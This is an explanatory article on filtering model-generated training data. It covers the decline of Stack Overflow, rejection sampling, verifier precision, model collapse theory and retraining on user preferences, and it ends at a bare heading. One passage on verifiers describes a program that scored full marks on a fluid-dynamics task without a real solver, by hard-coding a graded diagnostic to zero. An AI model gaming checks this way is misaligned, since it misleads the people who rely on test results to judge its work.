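# Curating model-generated training data with user feedback and verified outcomes

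## How model-generated answers become training data

Until recently, people wrote nearly all the text that language models learn from. Developers now also train models on answers from other models or from earlier versions of the same model. Many of these answers are wrong, so each is only a candidate answer until a filter selects it for the training set. The filter can be a person's vote, a program that runs the answer's code, a second model acting as judge, or the record of whether an agent (a model that works through many steps with tools) finished its task.

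Programming shows why the choice has become pressing. For over a decade, programmers who got stuck posted questions on Stack Overflow, a public site where strangers replied and readers voted the replies up or down. Model developers trained on these exchanges. Programmers now ask a chatbot instead, and the exchange stays in a company's logs. In Coding Horror's *You Can't "Vibe Code" Love*, Stack Overflow co-founder Jeff Atwood welcomes the end of duplicate questions but asks where the next training data will come from.

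### The decline of public questions and answers

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of the loss. It compares weekly posts on Stack Overflow with those on four similar sites between January 2022 and May 2023, covering 48 weeks before ChatGPT's release and 25 after it. Two of the comparison sites serve programmers in Russia and China, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT. The other two, Mathematics and MathOverflow, cover university and research mathematics, which the free ChatGPT of the time handled badly. Subtracting the change on these sites from the change on Stack Overflow removes the effect of holidays and other shocks common to all five. After this adjustment, the fall in Stack Overflow posts averaged 15% over the six months following the release and reached about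 25% by the end of April 2023. The raw count fell from around 60,000 posts a week to 40,000.

It is unclear how much of that fall ChatGPT caused. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, argue that comparing Stack Overflow with other websites cannot separate ChatGPT's effect from problems specific to Stack Overflow. Gergely Orosz (2025), in *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?*, describes two such problems, in that newcomers found the moderation hostile and programmers were moving to Discord groups and video. Ibrahim and Zaki compared 26 Reddit communities for practical advice with 90 hobby communities. They found no decline in posts over the first six months, and ruled out a decline larger than 3.4%. The advice communities cover law, money and medicine as well as technical support, so the result is limited evidence about programmers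 in particular, but it is evidence against a general decline in asking strangers for help.

KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) reports that new questions on Stack Overflow fell from a peak of 207,169 in March 2014 to 109,120 in November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, and 969 in September 2026. The monthly count had therefore nearly halved before ChatGPT was released. Annual totals in PPC Land (2026) fell from 1,336,266 questions in 2022 to 108,981 in 2025. Both series come from a public database that omits deleted questions, so the counts for the early months are probably too low, and the count for a given month changes with the date of the query. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of surveyed developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025.

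Easy questions declined faster than hard ones. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a model to grade the difficulty of 54,600 questions about Python. Basic questions made up about 33% of the total before ChatGPT and 6.7% three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. The decline in easier questions was concentrated in topics on which the site already had plenty of material. Advanced questions still fell in number, because the total dropped by more than 95%, which outweighs a threefold or fourfold rise in share.

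The number of answers also fell. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) found that people who regularly answered questions on the site wrote far fewer answers after the release. In one comparison, 4,506 people who had answered before the release did not answer afterwards, and only 611 new people did.

*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) notes that the same figures would appear if programmers' reasoning had moved to private chats and company wikis, so they don't prove that programmers reason less. Stack Overflow's management makes a similar argument in a reply reproduced in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026). It says that 64% of respondents to its 2026 survey visit less often for simple questions, and that developers report coming to the site to check what an AI told them. The move matters for training data even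 if no knowledge has disappeared. Public threads were open to every developer and included other people's corrections, while a chat log belongs to one company. That company has a vast supply of questions with model-written answers and needs a way to tell which answers to trust. Orosz guessed that future models might make up for the missing threads by trying out solutions and validating them, which is roughly what developers now do.

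### Generate, judge, keep, train

A model generates one or more candidate answers to each question. A filter judges the answers, and the developer trains a model on only those that pass. The new model can generate the next batch, which makes the procedure a self-consuming loop. Without the filter, repeated rounds risk model collapse, a loss of quality or diversity.

One example is *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a model for agents that act in the physical world. Its developers sampled four candidate answers to each query, each with its chain of reasoning, and filtered them by three criteria, one of which favoured queries whose surviving candidates agreed on the final answer. They then used the remaining examples, about a million, to retrain the model from an earlier, clean copy. Agreement is an easy-to-check proxy for correctness, but it cannot reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

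Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, adjusting its weights to make those examples more probable. A reward model is a separate model trained to score answers, usually using people's comparisons of answers. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a reward for each, and is adjusted so that answers with higher rewards become more probable and those with lower rewards less probable.

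When the last step of the loop is fine-tuning, the whole is rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the version with a reward model as the filter, and remarks that the method is very common and poorly documented. It differs from reinforcement learning in its treatment of failures. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) writes the update for a question x as an average over V, the set of correct answers in the sample:

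(1/|V|) Σ ∇ log π(y | x), summed over the answers y in V

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y, and ∇ is the direction to move the weights to raise that probability. Wrong answers do not appear in the expression, and the algorithm skips the question if V is empty.

Suppose one of four candidate answers is correct. Rejection sampling gives the correct answer a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0. A common form of reinforcement learning subtracts the group's average reward, here 0.25, so the correct answer gets a weight of 0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. Training then directly lowers the probability of the three failures. If all four answers fail, every weight is zero under both methods, and neither learns from the group. Fine-tuning on the correct answer also makes other answers less likely, since probabilities must sum to one, but it does not single out the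 mistakes. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) lists the lack of an explicit penalty for errors that recur among rejected answers as one of the main weaknesses of rejection sampling.

In return, the developer gets a fixed set of examples to inspect, store and reuse. The two methods can also be combined, as in Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0, which uses rejection sampling between two rounds of reinforcement learning.

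### What each filter measures

Filters fall into three families, the first of which is votes and reactions. Explicit feedback is a vote, a rating or a thumbs-up, while implicit feedback is what the developer infers from behaviour, such as a programmer keeping a suggested edit or asking the same thing again. A vote measures approval, and votes added up over many people measure popularity, which need not track correctness or anything else about the content. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues used Stack Overflow's votes as a measure of quality and found almost no change in the months after ChatGPT, though they acknowledged that votes miss much of what quality means. Han and colleagues read the questions themselves and found that their difficulty changed steadily over three years. The two results cover different periods, so they do not contradict each other, but a developer watching only the votes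 could easily have missed the change in difficulty.

A user's feedback reflects only what that user could see. Someone who pastes in a function and sees it run has good reason to give it a thumbs-up, even if it will later fail on an input they haven't tried.

Execution is the second family. A program runs the candidate code against a set of tests or compares a final number with a known answer. The result is a verified outcome, meaning one that has been checked against the world or a specification, and a filter that aims at correctness in this way is a verifier. Passing a test shows only that the work conforms to the test. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) notes that unit tests treat code as a black box, comparing its outputs on fixed inputs, and can both pass incorrect code and reject correct code. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a task that asked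 for a fluid-dynamics solver. A 134-line program with no computational grid received full marks because it evaluated formulas printed in the task's specification and set one of the graded diagnostics to zero by hand. The three strongest models had written real solvers, but the test did not distinguish their work from this program. An audit of the suite found 28 defects in the verifiers, of which 24 failed correct work and two passed incorrect work. Proof checkers are the exception, since they accept only proofs that follow from the stated axioms.

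Methods in the third family keep or discard a trajectory, the full record of an agent's actions, the results it saw and its final output, based on whether the agent succeeded at its task. *EvolveSearch* (2025), which trains an agent to search the web, keeps only attempts whose reward reaches a set threshold, and among several good attempts at one query it keeps the one that used its tools most. Because success is measured at the end of an attempt, wasteful or mistaken steps along the way also enter the training set, and EvolveSearch's second rule favors long attempts.

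A second model can replace any of these. Reward models predict people's preferences, and judge models estimate whether an answer is correct, though they also make errors.

### The precision of the kept set

A filter's usefulness for training depends on the share of kept answers that are in fact good, which is the precision of the kept set. Three quantities fix it. Let p be the share of candidates that are good, a the rate at which the filter accepts good ones, and f its false-accept rate, the share of bad candidates it lets through. Then

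precision = pa / (pa + (1 − p)f)

A filter's precision is the share of the answers it accepts that are good, and it depends on how many of the candidates are good to begin with. For example, consider a filter that accepts 95% of good answers and 10% of bad ones. If 200 of 1,000 candidates are good, it keeps 190 good answers and 80 bad ones, for a precision of about 70%. On a harder subject, where only 20 of 1,000 candidates are good, the same filter keeps 19 good answers and 98 bad ones, and its precision is about 16%.

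| Share of candidates that are good | Accepts 95% of good, 10% of bad | Accepts 95% of good, 1% of bad | Accepts 93% of good, 51% of bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 99% | 65% |
| 20% | 70% | 96% | 31% |
| 5% | 33% | 83% | 9% |
| 2% | 16% | 66% | 4% |

The last column uses rates from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), measured for a pool of eight language-model judges on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The judges recognised correct answers well but accepted half of the wrong ones. For hard problems, precision depends almost entirely on the false-accept rate, f. With p at 2%, accepting every correct answer instead of 95% of them would raise precision only from 16% to 17%, whereas reaching 90% precision would require a false-accept rate of about 0.2%.

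Generating more candidates yields more kept answers but does not raise their average quality. According to *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), if a system resamples until its verifier accepts an answer, the chance that the accepted answer is correct approaches the verifier's precision but does not exceed it. The paper calls the difference between that precision and the generator's unaided accuracy the verifier gain. Across the 37 models tested, the gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when the verifier came from a different model family, which is a problem for any loop in which one model both writes and judges the answers.

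The formula also reconciles two findings that look contradictory. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reports that, among programs that had passed the original tests of HumanEval, a coding benchmark, those by weaker models failed a much larger test suite more often. Iyengar found on the same benchmark that wrong programs are more likely to pass when a stronger model wrote them, with the false-accept rate f rising from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, to 31% for GPT-4o. If the tests accept all correct programs, precision is 88% for a weak model that is right 10% of the time with f at 1.5%, and 97% for a strong model that is right 90% of the time with f at 31%. The strong model's errors are harder to catch, but there are far fewer of them. Because f changes with the model, a developer who upgrades the generator has to measure the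 filter again.

Adding judges does not reliably fix a weak filter. Extra votes raise precision only when they lower the ratio of f, the share of wrong answers accepted, to a, the share of right answers accepted. On MATH-500, Iyengar replaced one judge's verdict with the majority of nine calls, and acceptance rose slightly for right and wrong answers alike, because a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same change cut false accepts by a quarter.

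Average accuracy hides how unreliable filtered answers are on problems the model rarely solves. In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved a MATH problem 27% of the time on average, but it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. At p = 0.27, the filter in the worked example keeps a set of answers that is 78% correct. However, if the developer draws equally many candidates for every problem, roughly a tenth of the kept answers come from those 44 problems, and nearly all of these are wrong. Stroebl and colleagues point out that training data collected by rejection sampling against an imperfect verifier will contain mislabelled examples. If the advanced questions that now dominate Stack Overflow are also the ones models rarely get right, filtered model output will be least reliable on the subjects people still ask about there.

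## Mathematical models of retraining with an imperfect checker

The precision of the kept set describes one round of filtering. Small errors can grow or fade over the many rounds of a self-consuming loop. Several research groups have worked out when each happens, using mathematical models simple enough to solve on paper.

### Collapse without a filter

The standard account of model collapse comes from Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They distinguish an early stage, in which the model loses the rare cases in its data, from a late stage, in which its output varies little and bears little resemblance to the original data. The main cause is that any finite sample leaves things out. Limits on what the model can represent and flaws in the training procedure can make the loss worse.

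Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) calculated in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* how quickly words disappear when each model is trained on the previous model's output. The number of rounds before a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original corpus. The loss comes from sampling, and it happens even if each model copies the frequencies in its training data perfectly. When a developer draws M answers from such a model to train the next one, an answer with probability q is missing from the sample with probability (1 − q)^M, which is about 37% when q is 1/M. A missing answer has probability zero in the next model and cannot return. The number of different answers therefore never rises, and after enough rounds only one remains. Each answer's chance of being the last one equals its share of the original data.

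Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025), in *Lost in Retraining*, proved that the same thing happens in exponential families, a broad class of statistical models that are each fully determined by a few averages. Each refit leaves the expected value of those averages unchanged, so later refits don't correct chance deviations. The averages drift randomly until they reach a limit at which all the samples are alike on those measures, and then stop changing.

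Shumailov and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model, Meta's OPT-125m, on the wikitext2 text collection. They used it to generate a continuation for every passage, fine-tuned the next model on those continuations, and repeated the cycle. The models became worse at predicting real text. Later generations produced more of the sequences that the first model considered likely, but also a growing number of errors that it would never have made. The damage was minor when they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round.

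### What outside data can and cannot do

That experiment discarded most or all of the earlier data at every round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that real training sets grow instead, with new synthetic text joining the old human text. They compared the two cases in linear regression, the fitting of a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If C is the error of the first model, which saw only real data, the error after n rounds is

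replacing the data: C × n

accumulating the data: C × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which stays below 1.645 × C

The i-th batch makes up 1/i of the accumulated data, and its contribution to the squared error is proportional to the square of that fraction. After ten rounds, the error is 10C in the first case and about 1.55C in the second.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in language models of 9 to 125 million parameters, trained from scratch on simple children's stories. Error on held-out stories rose when synthetic stories replaced the old data, and stayed level or fell when they were added to it. The larger data set does not explain the difference, because models still got worse with an equally large set that was wholly synthetic. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the stability came from reference data, meaning data from outside the loop, rather than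 from human authorship. The result was weaker for a generator of face images, whose error still rose slowly when data accumulated and whose faces lost details such as glasses.

Jangjoo and colleagues, whose work appeared in Physical Review Letters in 2026, found that a single outside data point in each round can be enough to prevent collapse, however many synthetic points accompany it. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. In the long run the parameters θ settle into a distribution proportional to

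exp(−2m × D(q, θ))

where m is the number of outside points per round, q is the distribution they come from, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model lies from q. The likelihood of 2m real observations has the same form. One outside point per round therefore prevents collapse but leaves the model about as uncertain as if it had been fitted to two data points. King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI data cannibalism* presents the result as a foundation for building future AI systems. Jangjoo and colleagues themselves caution that large neural networks operate in a very different regime from the classical statistics they assume.

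Web data mixes generated text with old and new human text, usually without labels to tell them apart. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) studies this mixture for a repeatedly fitted bell curve and gives a criterion for avoiding collapse. A developer could also try to remove the generated text. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) derives the share of real data that remains after an imperfect detector screens the mixture. The expression is the precision formula with "real" in place of "good". Because such a detector selects text by origin, it would discard a correct proof written by a model.

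All of these remedies limit damage, but in the regression model, the error with accumulated data never falls below C, the error of the first model. The loop can improve on the first model only if someone adds information about which synthetic examples are right.

### The threshold at which selection works

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, add a filter. Their theoretical task is to sort points into two classes. The points are genuine, but a model has supplied the labels, and a share e of these labels is wrong. A filter keeps correct labels at rate a and wrong ones at rate f, deciding on each example independently. A new linear classifier then learns from what is left. With unlimited data it matches the best possible classifier everywhere if e is below

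e* = a / (a + f)

and gets everything backwards if e is above it.

At the threshold, half of the kept labels are correct. With two classes, a wrong label pushes the classifier in the opposite direction from a right one, and with unlimited data the more common kind determines the outcome. Without a filter, a and f are both 1 and the classifier tolerates an error rate of up to 50%. A filter that accepts 95% of good answers and 10% of bad ones raises the limit to about 90%. Iyengar's panel of judges, with rates of 93% and 51%, would raise it only to 65%.

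With limited data, the change is gradual. In simulations, a perfect filter gave the same results as training on correctly labelled data. One weak filter worked best with around 10,000 selected examples and did worse with more, because extra data reduces random error but not the filter's bias.

Feng and colleagues then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to compute the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices. After training on 200,000 correct examples, it came within 1% of the right answer 20.2% of the time. When it produced 50 candidate answers to each problem, at least one was right 60.4% of the time, but the candidate it ranked highest was right only 19.2% of the time.

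A new model trained on ten million unfiltered answers, 50 times the original amount of data, was worse than the generator. Filtering with a perfect check nearly doubled the accuracy. The researchers then weakened the check so that it passed a set fraction of wrong answers at random. With ten million examples, the new model overtook the generator when e* reached about 0.65, meaning the check passed about 54% of the wrong answers. If the generator was right 20.2% of the time, only about a third of the kept answers were correct at that point. The half-correct threshold therefore does not apply exactly, even to this small task. One likely reason is that wrong eigenvalues scatter in many directions, whereas a two-class problem has only one wrong label per example.

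Feng and colleagues' last test used news summaries. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 articles with professional summaries, then had it summarise all the articles. They scored its summaries by ROUGE-1, which counts the words shared with the professional version. Training on the best-scoring eighth of the synthetic summaries produced a better model than training on all the professional ones. When the newer Llama-3 chose the summaries, the result was no better than random selection, although Llama-3 wrote better summaries than the fine-tuned Llama-2. Llama-2 did better at choosing among its own summaries, perhaps because it favoured articles that were easy to learn from. Its summaries also covered articles that had not been in its first training set, so the improvement did not come from its selection alone. Feng and colleagues recommend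 estimating e* on a sample before training, because a model's skill at a task is a poor guide to its skill as a filter.

### Where repeated filtering leads

The theorem covers one round. If each new model reproduced its training set exactly and the filter's mistakes were random in every round, each round would multiply the ratio of good to bad answers by a/f. With a at 95% and f at 10%, a model that starts out right 2% of the time would reach 16% after one round, 65% after two and 95% after three. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a similar condition for reinforcement learning with a noisy verifier, in which bad answers disappear if a is greater than f and come to dominate if a is smaller.

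However, a fixed set of tests repeats its mistakes rather than making them at random, so a wrong program that passed in the first round will pass again in the second. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a verifier whose mistakes persist in this way.

They use linear regression, where the aim is to find the true coefficients θ* that connect an input x to a noisy output y. The developer makes a first estimate from a small set of real data and uses it to generate synthetic pairs of x and y. The verifier, which could be a person or a stronger model, has its own idea of the coefficients, θc. It answers yes to a pair if

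|y − x·θc| ≤ r‖x‖ + σc

and no otherwise. Here r is the verifier's tolerance, ‖x‖ is the size of the input and σc is an allowance for noise. The distance between θc and θ* is the verifier's bias, and a smaller r makes it more selective. The developer learns only the yes or no, fits a new estimate to the accepted pairs, and repeats the procedure.

The proof breaks the problem into separate estimates of single numbers. For example, suppose a quantity has a true mean of 5 and individual measurements have a standard deviation of 1. A small real sample gives an estimate of 5.3, and the verifier accepts values between 4 and 6. If the developer generates a very large number of values around 5.3, more of them lie above 6 than below 4, so the verifier removes more high values than low ones and the accepted values average about 5.09. The next round gives about 5.03.

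Now suppose the verifier is biased and accepts values from 4.2 to 6.2. Starting from 5.3, the estimate moves to 5.23, then 5.21, and settles at 5.2, the middle of the accepted range. That is still an improvement, but a developer who started with a better estimate of 5.1 would also end at 5.2 and would have been better off without the verifier.

Yi and colleagues express this as a trade between variance and bias. With n₀ real observations, the expected squared error before filtering is σ²/n₀, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. After one round with n₁ accepted synthetic examples, it is approximately

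σ² × [ m₂/n₁ + m₁² + (m₂² + m₁m₃)/n₀ ]

The three m terms describe how the verifier's limits affect values scattered around the truth. m₁ is the shift in their average, m₂ is the variance that remains, which is always below 1, and m₃ measures their lopsidedness. The formula's first term shrinks as the developer generates more data. For the unbiased verifier in the example, m₁ and m₃ are zero and m₂ is 0.29, so with plentiful synthetic data the expected error falls to about 8% of its starting value. For the biased one, m₁² is about 0.02, and more data, real or synthetic, does not reduce it. By this formula, one round with the biased verifier helps a developer with fewer than about 45 real observations and harms one with more.

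Over many rounds, the estimate converges to θc, which Yi and colleagues call the verifier's "knowledge center". Each round shrinks the expected distance to θc by at least a fixed factor, apart from sampling noise that vanishes if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. With a stricter verifier, the estimate converges faster, but still to θc. Even with a perfect verifier, the process takes several rounds, because one round removes only part of the initial error. Without a verifier, the expected movement per round is zero, so accumulating data can hold the error steady but not reduce it. A verifier with only one limit is worse than a biased one with two, because if it rejects values only for being too high, the estimate drifts downward without end.

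### Tests on images and text

Yi and colleagues tested these predictions on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. They trained a variational autoencoder (VAE), an image generator, on only 500 of the images. The verifier was a second network that scored how real an image looked, and they trained its strongest version on all 60,000. In each of 40 rounds, they kept the top 10% of synthetic images for each digit and retrained the generator on them. They measured quality by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the statistical distance between generated and real images (lower is better). The best model retrained on filtered images reached an FID of 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000 real images. Quality degraded severely without filtering, and it plateaued early or declined with weaker verifiers.

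The gain was large because the verifier had seen 120 times as many real images as the generator. When the researchers initially trained the generator on all 60,000 images, filtering no longer improved FID, though it still prevented collapse. This agrees with the formula, in which filtering removes less variance from a better starting model but adds the same bias.

The bias can be seen in a second measure, negative ELBO, a standard loss for VAEs that is high when a model accounts poorly for real images it has not seen. It improved for the first 10 to 15 rounds and then worsened, reaching about 111 after 50 rounds, compared with 92.12 for the generator trained on all the real images. FID continued to improve over the same period, so a developer who tracked only FID would have missed the decline. Yi and colleagues attribute the difference between the two measures to a verifier that rewards realistic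 appearance and too often rejects digits that are hard to draw.

For text, they fine-tuned SmolLM2-135M, a language model with 135 million parameters, on an eighth of XSUM, a set of news articles with summaries. In each of 15 rounds, the model summarised the training articles, and the researchers retrained it on the eighth of its summaries with the highest ROUGE-1 scores against the reference versions. The model's test score rose in the early rounds and then levelled off. Without filtering, the score fluctuated around its starting point. This supports the predicted early gain, but it is weak evidence for convergence to a biased centre, because the filter used the same measure as the test. The plateau probably has another cause, such as the model's small size.

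### How little outside help is enough

Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025) show in *Escaping Collapse* that even a perfect verifier is not quite enough to keep the model improving, because it cannot help with a question that the model never answers correctly. They add a weak labeller, an outside source that answers at least a fraction β of the questions correctly but does not indicate which ones.

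In each round, the model generates k candidate answers to every question, and the check selects a correct one if there is one. Questions without a correct candidate go to the weak labeller, whose answers enter the training set unchecked but with a small total weight α. The developer then trains the next model on all the data accumulated so far. Once the labeller gets a question right, the new model gives that answer a reasonable probability, so the check is likely to find a correct answer among the model's k candidates in the next round.

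Amin and colleagues prove that the error rate falls below ε with high probability after

T ≥ ln(2/ε)/β + 2α/(βε) + 1

rounds, if k is large enough. Suppose the labeller is right only 10% of the time and the developer wants an error rate of 5%, with α also at 5%. The formula gives 58 rounds, and a set of 7,000 questions would require about 170 candidates per question in each round. The proof assumes that the check never errs and that the model reproduces its training data exactly. It also assumes that the labeller's success rate stays above β as only the hardest questions remain, which is a strong assumption about human experts.

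They tested the idea with Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on school mathematics (GSM8K) and short Python programs (MBPP). The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Training | GSM8K, test problems | MBPP, test problems | MBPP, training problems solved in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 21.9 | 27.4 | 69.8 |
| Five rounds, no filter | 15.3 | 19.4 | 39.6 |
| Five rounds, correct answers only | 37.1 | 32.0 | 69.0 |
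| Five rounds, correct answers plus weak labels | 44.6 | 32.8 | 84.0 |

Filtering alone raised the rate at which the model solved MBPP training problems in a single try from 22.7% to 62.6%, but it did not raise the share the model could solve in 32 tries. The model had become reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, and only the weak labels helped it solve additional training problems. On new MBPP problems, the labels made almost no difference, possibly because the model had only 374 problems to learn from.

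In these experiments, the weak labeller was the original Gemma model, which had a fixed number of attempts to divide among the problems still unsolved. The researchers used known solutions to identify its correct answers, so the outside information again came from an answer key.

### What carries over to large language models

*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites Feng and colleagues and Amin and colleagues as evidence that a verified subset of synthetic data can outperform a full human-written data set. But the filters in those two studies relied on reference answers or tests that came with the original data. The experiments show that a model's own wording can replace human wording when a reliable reference is available, but they do not show that a model can replace human knowledge.

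The direction of the effect carries over to language models. Retraining without filtering degraded OPT-125m and Gemma, and filtering on correctness improved Gemma, Llama-2 and SmolLM2. These experiments used small models and at most 15 rounds of retraining, so they provide little evidence about the long-run limits in the theorems. The numerical thresholds and convergence rates apply only to the simplified settings and should not guide decisions about a real system.

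The assumption that errors are independent is the one most clearly at odds with practice. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined reinforcement learning against test suites with naturally occurring gaps. Wrong programs that passed the tests did not become more common overall, which is what the theory predicts for a filter that accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. They became rarer in one of three families of experiments, but in the other two their share stayed flat instead of declining towards zero. Nearly half of the reward given in error went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on tasks that static analysis could have identified in advance. A filter that performs well on average can therefore keep reinforcing the same mistake on the same kind of problem.

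The theorems also assume that the verifier's quality stays constant. Iyengar found that in practice the false-accept rate rises as the generator improves. A developer can counter this by adding tests or consulting new experts, which in Yi and colleagues' terms moves the knowledge center closer to the truth.

The regression model assumes a single set of true coefficients. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that natural language may have no single true model, and that their theory combines quality and diversity into one distance. The assumption is a reasonable approximation for arithmetic and for code with a precise specification. But a request for an essay or advice may have many good answers, and a filter that consistently prefers one kind will remove the others even if it never accepts a bad answer.

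## Mathematical models of retraining on the answers users choose

People who choose between several good drafts supply this kind of consistent preference. The image-generation service Midjourney shows four versions of each picture, and the user asks for a larger copy of the one they like best. The JourneyDB dataset keeps only the enlarged pictures, so a model trained on it learns from those choices. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) works out what happens when developers repeat such training for many rounds.

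### From users' choices to the next model

Let p(x) be the probability that the current model produces answer x, and let r(x) be a number for how much users like it. A user sees K candidate answers and picks x with probability

e^r(x) / (the sum of e^r over all K candidates)

Users' choices between two answers depend only on the difference in r. They choose the answer with the higher r 55% of the time when the difference is 0.2, and 95% of the time when it is 3.

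The developer trains the next model on the picks alone. If that model reproduces the picks exactly, its probability for x is

p′(x) = p(x) × H(x), where H(x) is the average of K e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + e^r(x₂) + … + e^r(x_K))

The average is taken over the rivals x₂ to x_K, which also come from the current model, and the factor K accounts for the K places x could occupy. H(x) is above 1 for answers that usually beat their rivals and below 1 for answers that usually lose. It never exceeds K, so a short list of candidates limits how much one round of retraining can change the model.

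With a long list, the sum in the denominator is close to K times the average of e^r, and the update simplifies to

p′(x) = p(x) e^r(x) / (the average of e^r under the current model)

Each round multiplies the odds of answer x over answer y by e^(r(x) − r(y)). After t rounds, the probability of x is proportional to p₀(x) e^(t r(x)), where p₀(x) is its probability under the first model.

The same expression appears in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of fitting a model to people's preferences. There, the developer looks for the model π that maximises

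average reward − β × D(π, p₀)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and β sets the penalty for moving away from the first model. The solution is proportional to p₀(x) e^(r(x)/β), which matches the retraining loop if β = 1/t. Ten rounds of retraining on users' picks therefore have the same effect as RLHF with a penalty of 0.1, and 20 rounds correspond to 0.05. Ferbach and colleagues find the match surprising, because the developer in the loop never sees r or the rejected candidates. The two procedures also differ in who sets the penalty. In RLHF the developer chooses β, while in the loop it shrinks with every round, whether or not anyone intends it to.

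Ferbach and colleagues also prove that users like the output more and more. If r* is the highest r among the answers that the first model can produce, then

new average of e^r ≥ old average of e^r + ((K − 1)/K) × (variance of e^r) / e^r*

The average cannot rise above e^r*, so the gains must shrink toward zero. Each gain is at least proportional to the variance, so the variance must shrink toward zero too. In the end the model produces only the answers users like most, those at level r*, and these keep their original proportions relative to one another.

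This derivation assumes unlimited samples and perfect training, so it leaves out the sampling losses that cause model collapse. Users' choices remove variety even without those losses. Retraining on these choices also cannot produce an answer that users like better than the best one the first model could give.

### Two equally correct styles

Suppose a model explains things in either of two styles, both always correct, and users like one slightly more, with an r that is 0.2 higher. Each user sees two candidates. If the favoured style has share p, both candidates have that style with probability p², and the two styles meet with probability 2p(1 − p), in which case the favoured one wins 55% of the time. Its share in the next model is

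p′ = p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.5498 = p + 0.0997 p(1 − p)

The favoured style starts at 50% and gains about 2.5 percentage points in the first round. It reaches 73% after 10 rounds, 88% after 20 and more than 99% after 50. The other style nearly disappears, even though almost half the users prefer it in a head-to-head comparison.

The favoured style spreads faster when users choose from more candidates. The factor (K − 1)/K in the theorem is one half for two candidates and three quarters for Midjourney's four. With a very long list of candidates, the favoured style reaches 88% after 10 rounds.

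If half of each round's training data is reference data in which the two styles are equally common, the favoured style settles at about 52.5%. The users' preference still pushes its share up, but each round the reference data pulls it halfway back to 50%. With less reference data the style settles at a higher share, 69% if reference data makes up 10% of the training data and 95% if it makes up 1%, so even 1% prevents complete takeover.

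Ferbach and colleagues' general guarantee has a stricter condition, that reference data make up more than (K − 1)/K of the mixture. This is over half for two candidates and over three quarters for four. With two candidates and 60% reference data, no answer can become more than three times as common as in the reference data. The half-and-half case above is stable but lies just outside the guarantee. Under the guarantee, users' choices still keep the average of e^r above its value in the reference data.

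Reference data also makes the outcome less sensitive to small changes in taste. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) finds that training on picks alone is unstable under bounded changes to r, whereas a loop with reference data is stable. In the two-style example, if users liked the second style more by 0.2, the first style's long-run share would be 0% instead of 100% when the model trains on picks alone, and 47.5% instead of 52.5% when half the data is reference data.

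### A neutral rule that produced a biased model

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, including planes, cats and trucks. They began with an image generator trained on the 50,000 training photographs. In each round it produced 50,000 images, and simulated users picked 2,500 of them for retraining. An image classifier supplied r.

In the first test, r depended on the classifier's estimated probability that the image showed a plane. Over ten rounds, the generator's output collapsed to planes, as the theorem predicts.

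In the second test, r was proportional to the classifier's confidence in its best guess, whatever the class. This rule doesn't single out any class, but the classifier is more confident about some classes than others, and the shares of the ten classes became more and more unequal. A standard measure of how realistic the images look improved over the same rounds.

When real photographs made up two thirds of the training data, the classes stayed roughly equal, and average reward rose before levelling off. The experiment used one small data set and simulated choices, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a real product. But it does show that if the quality a filter rewards is more common in some groups than in others, the filter can amplify a bias that nobody put into it.

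### Users who disagree

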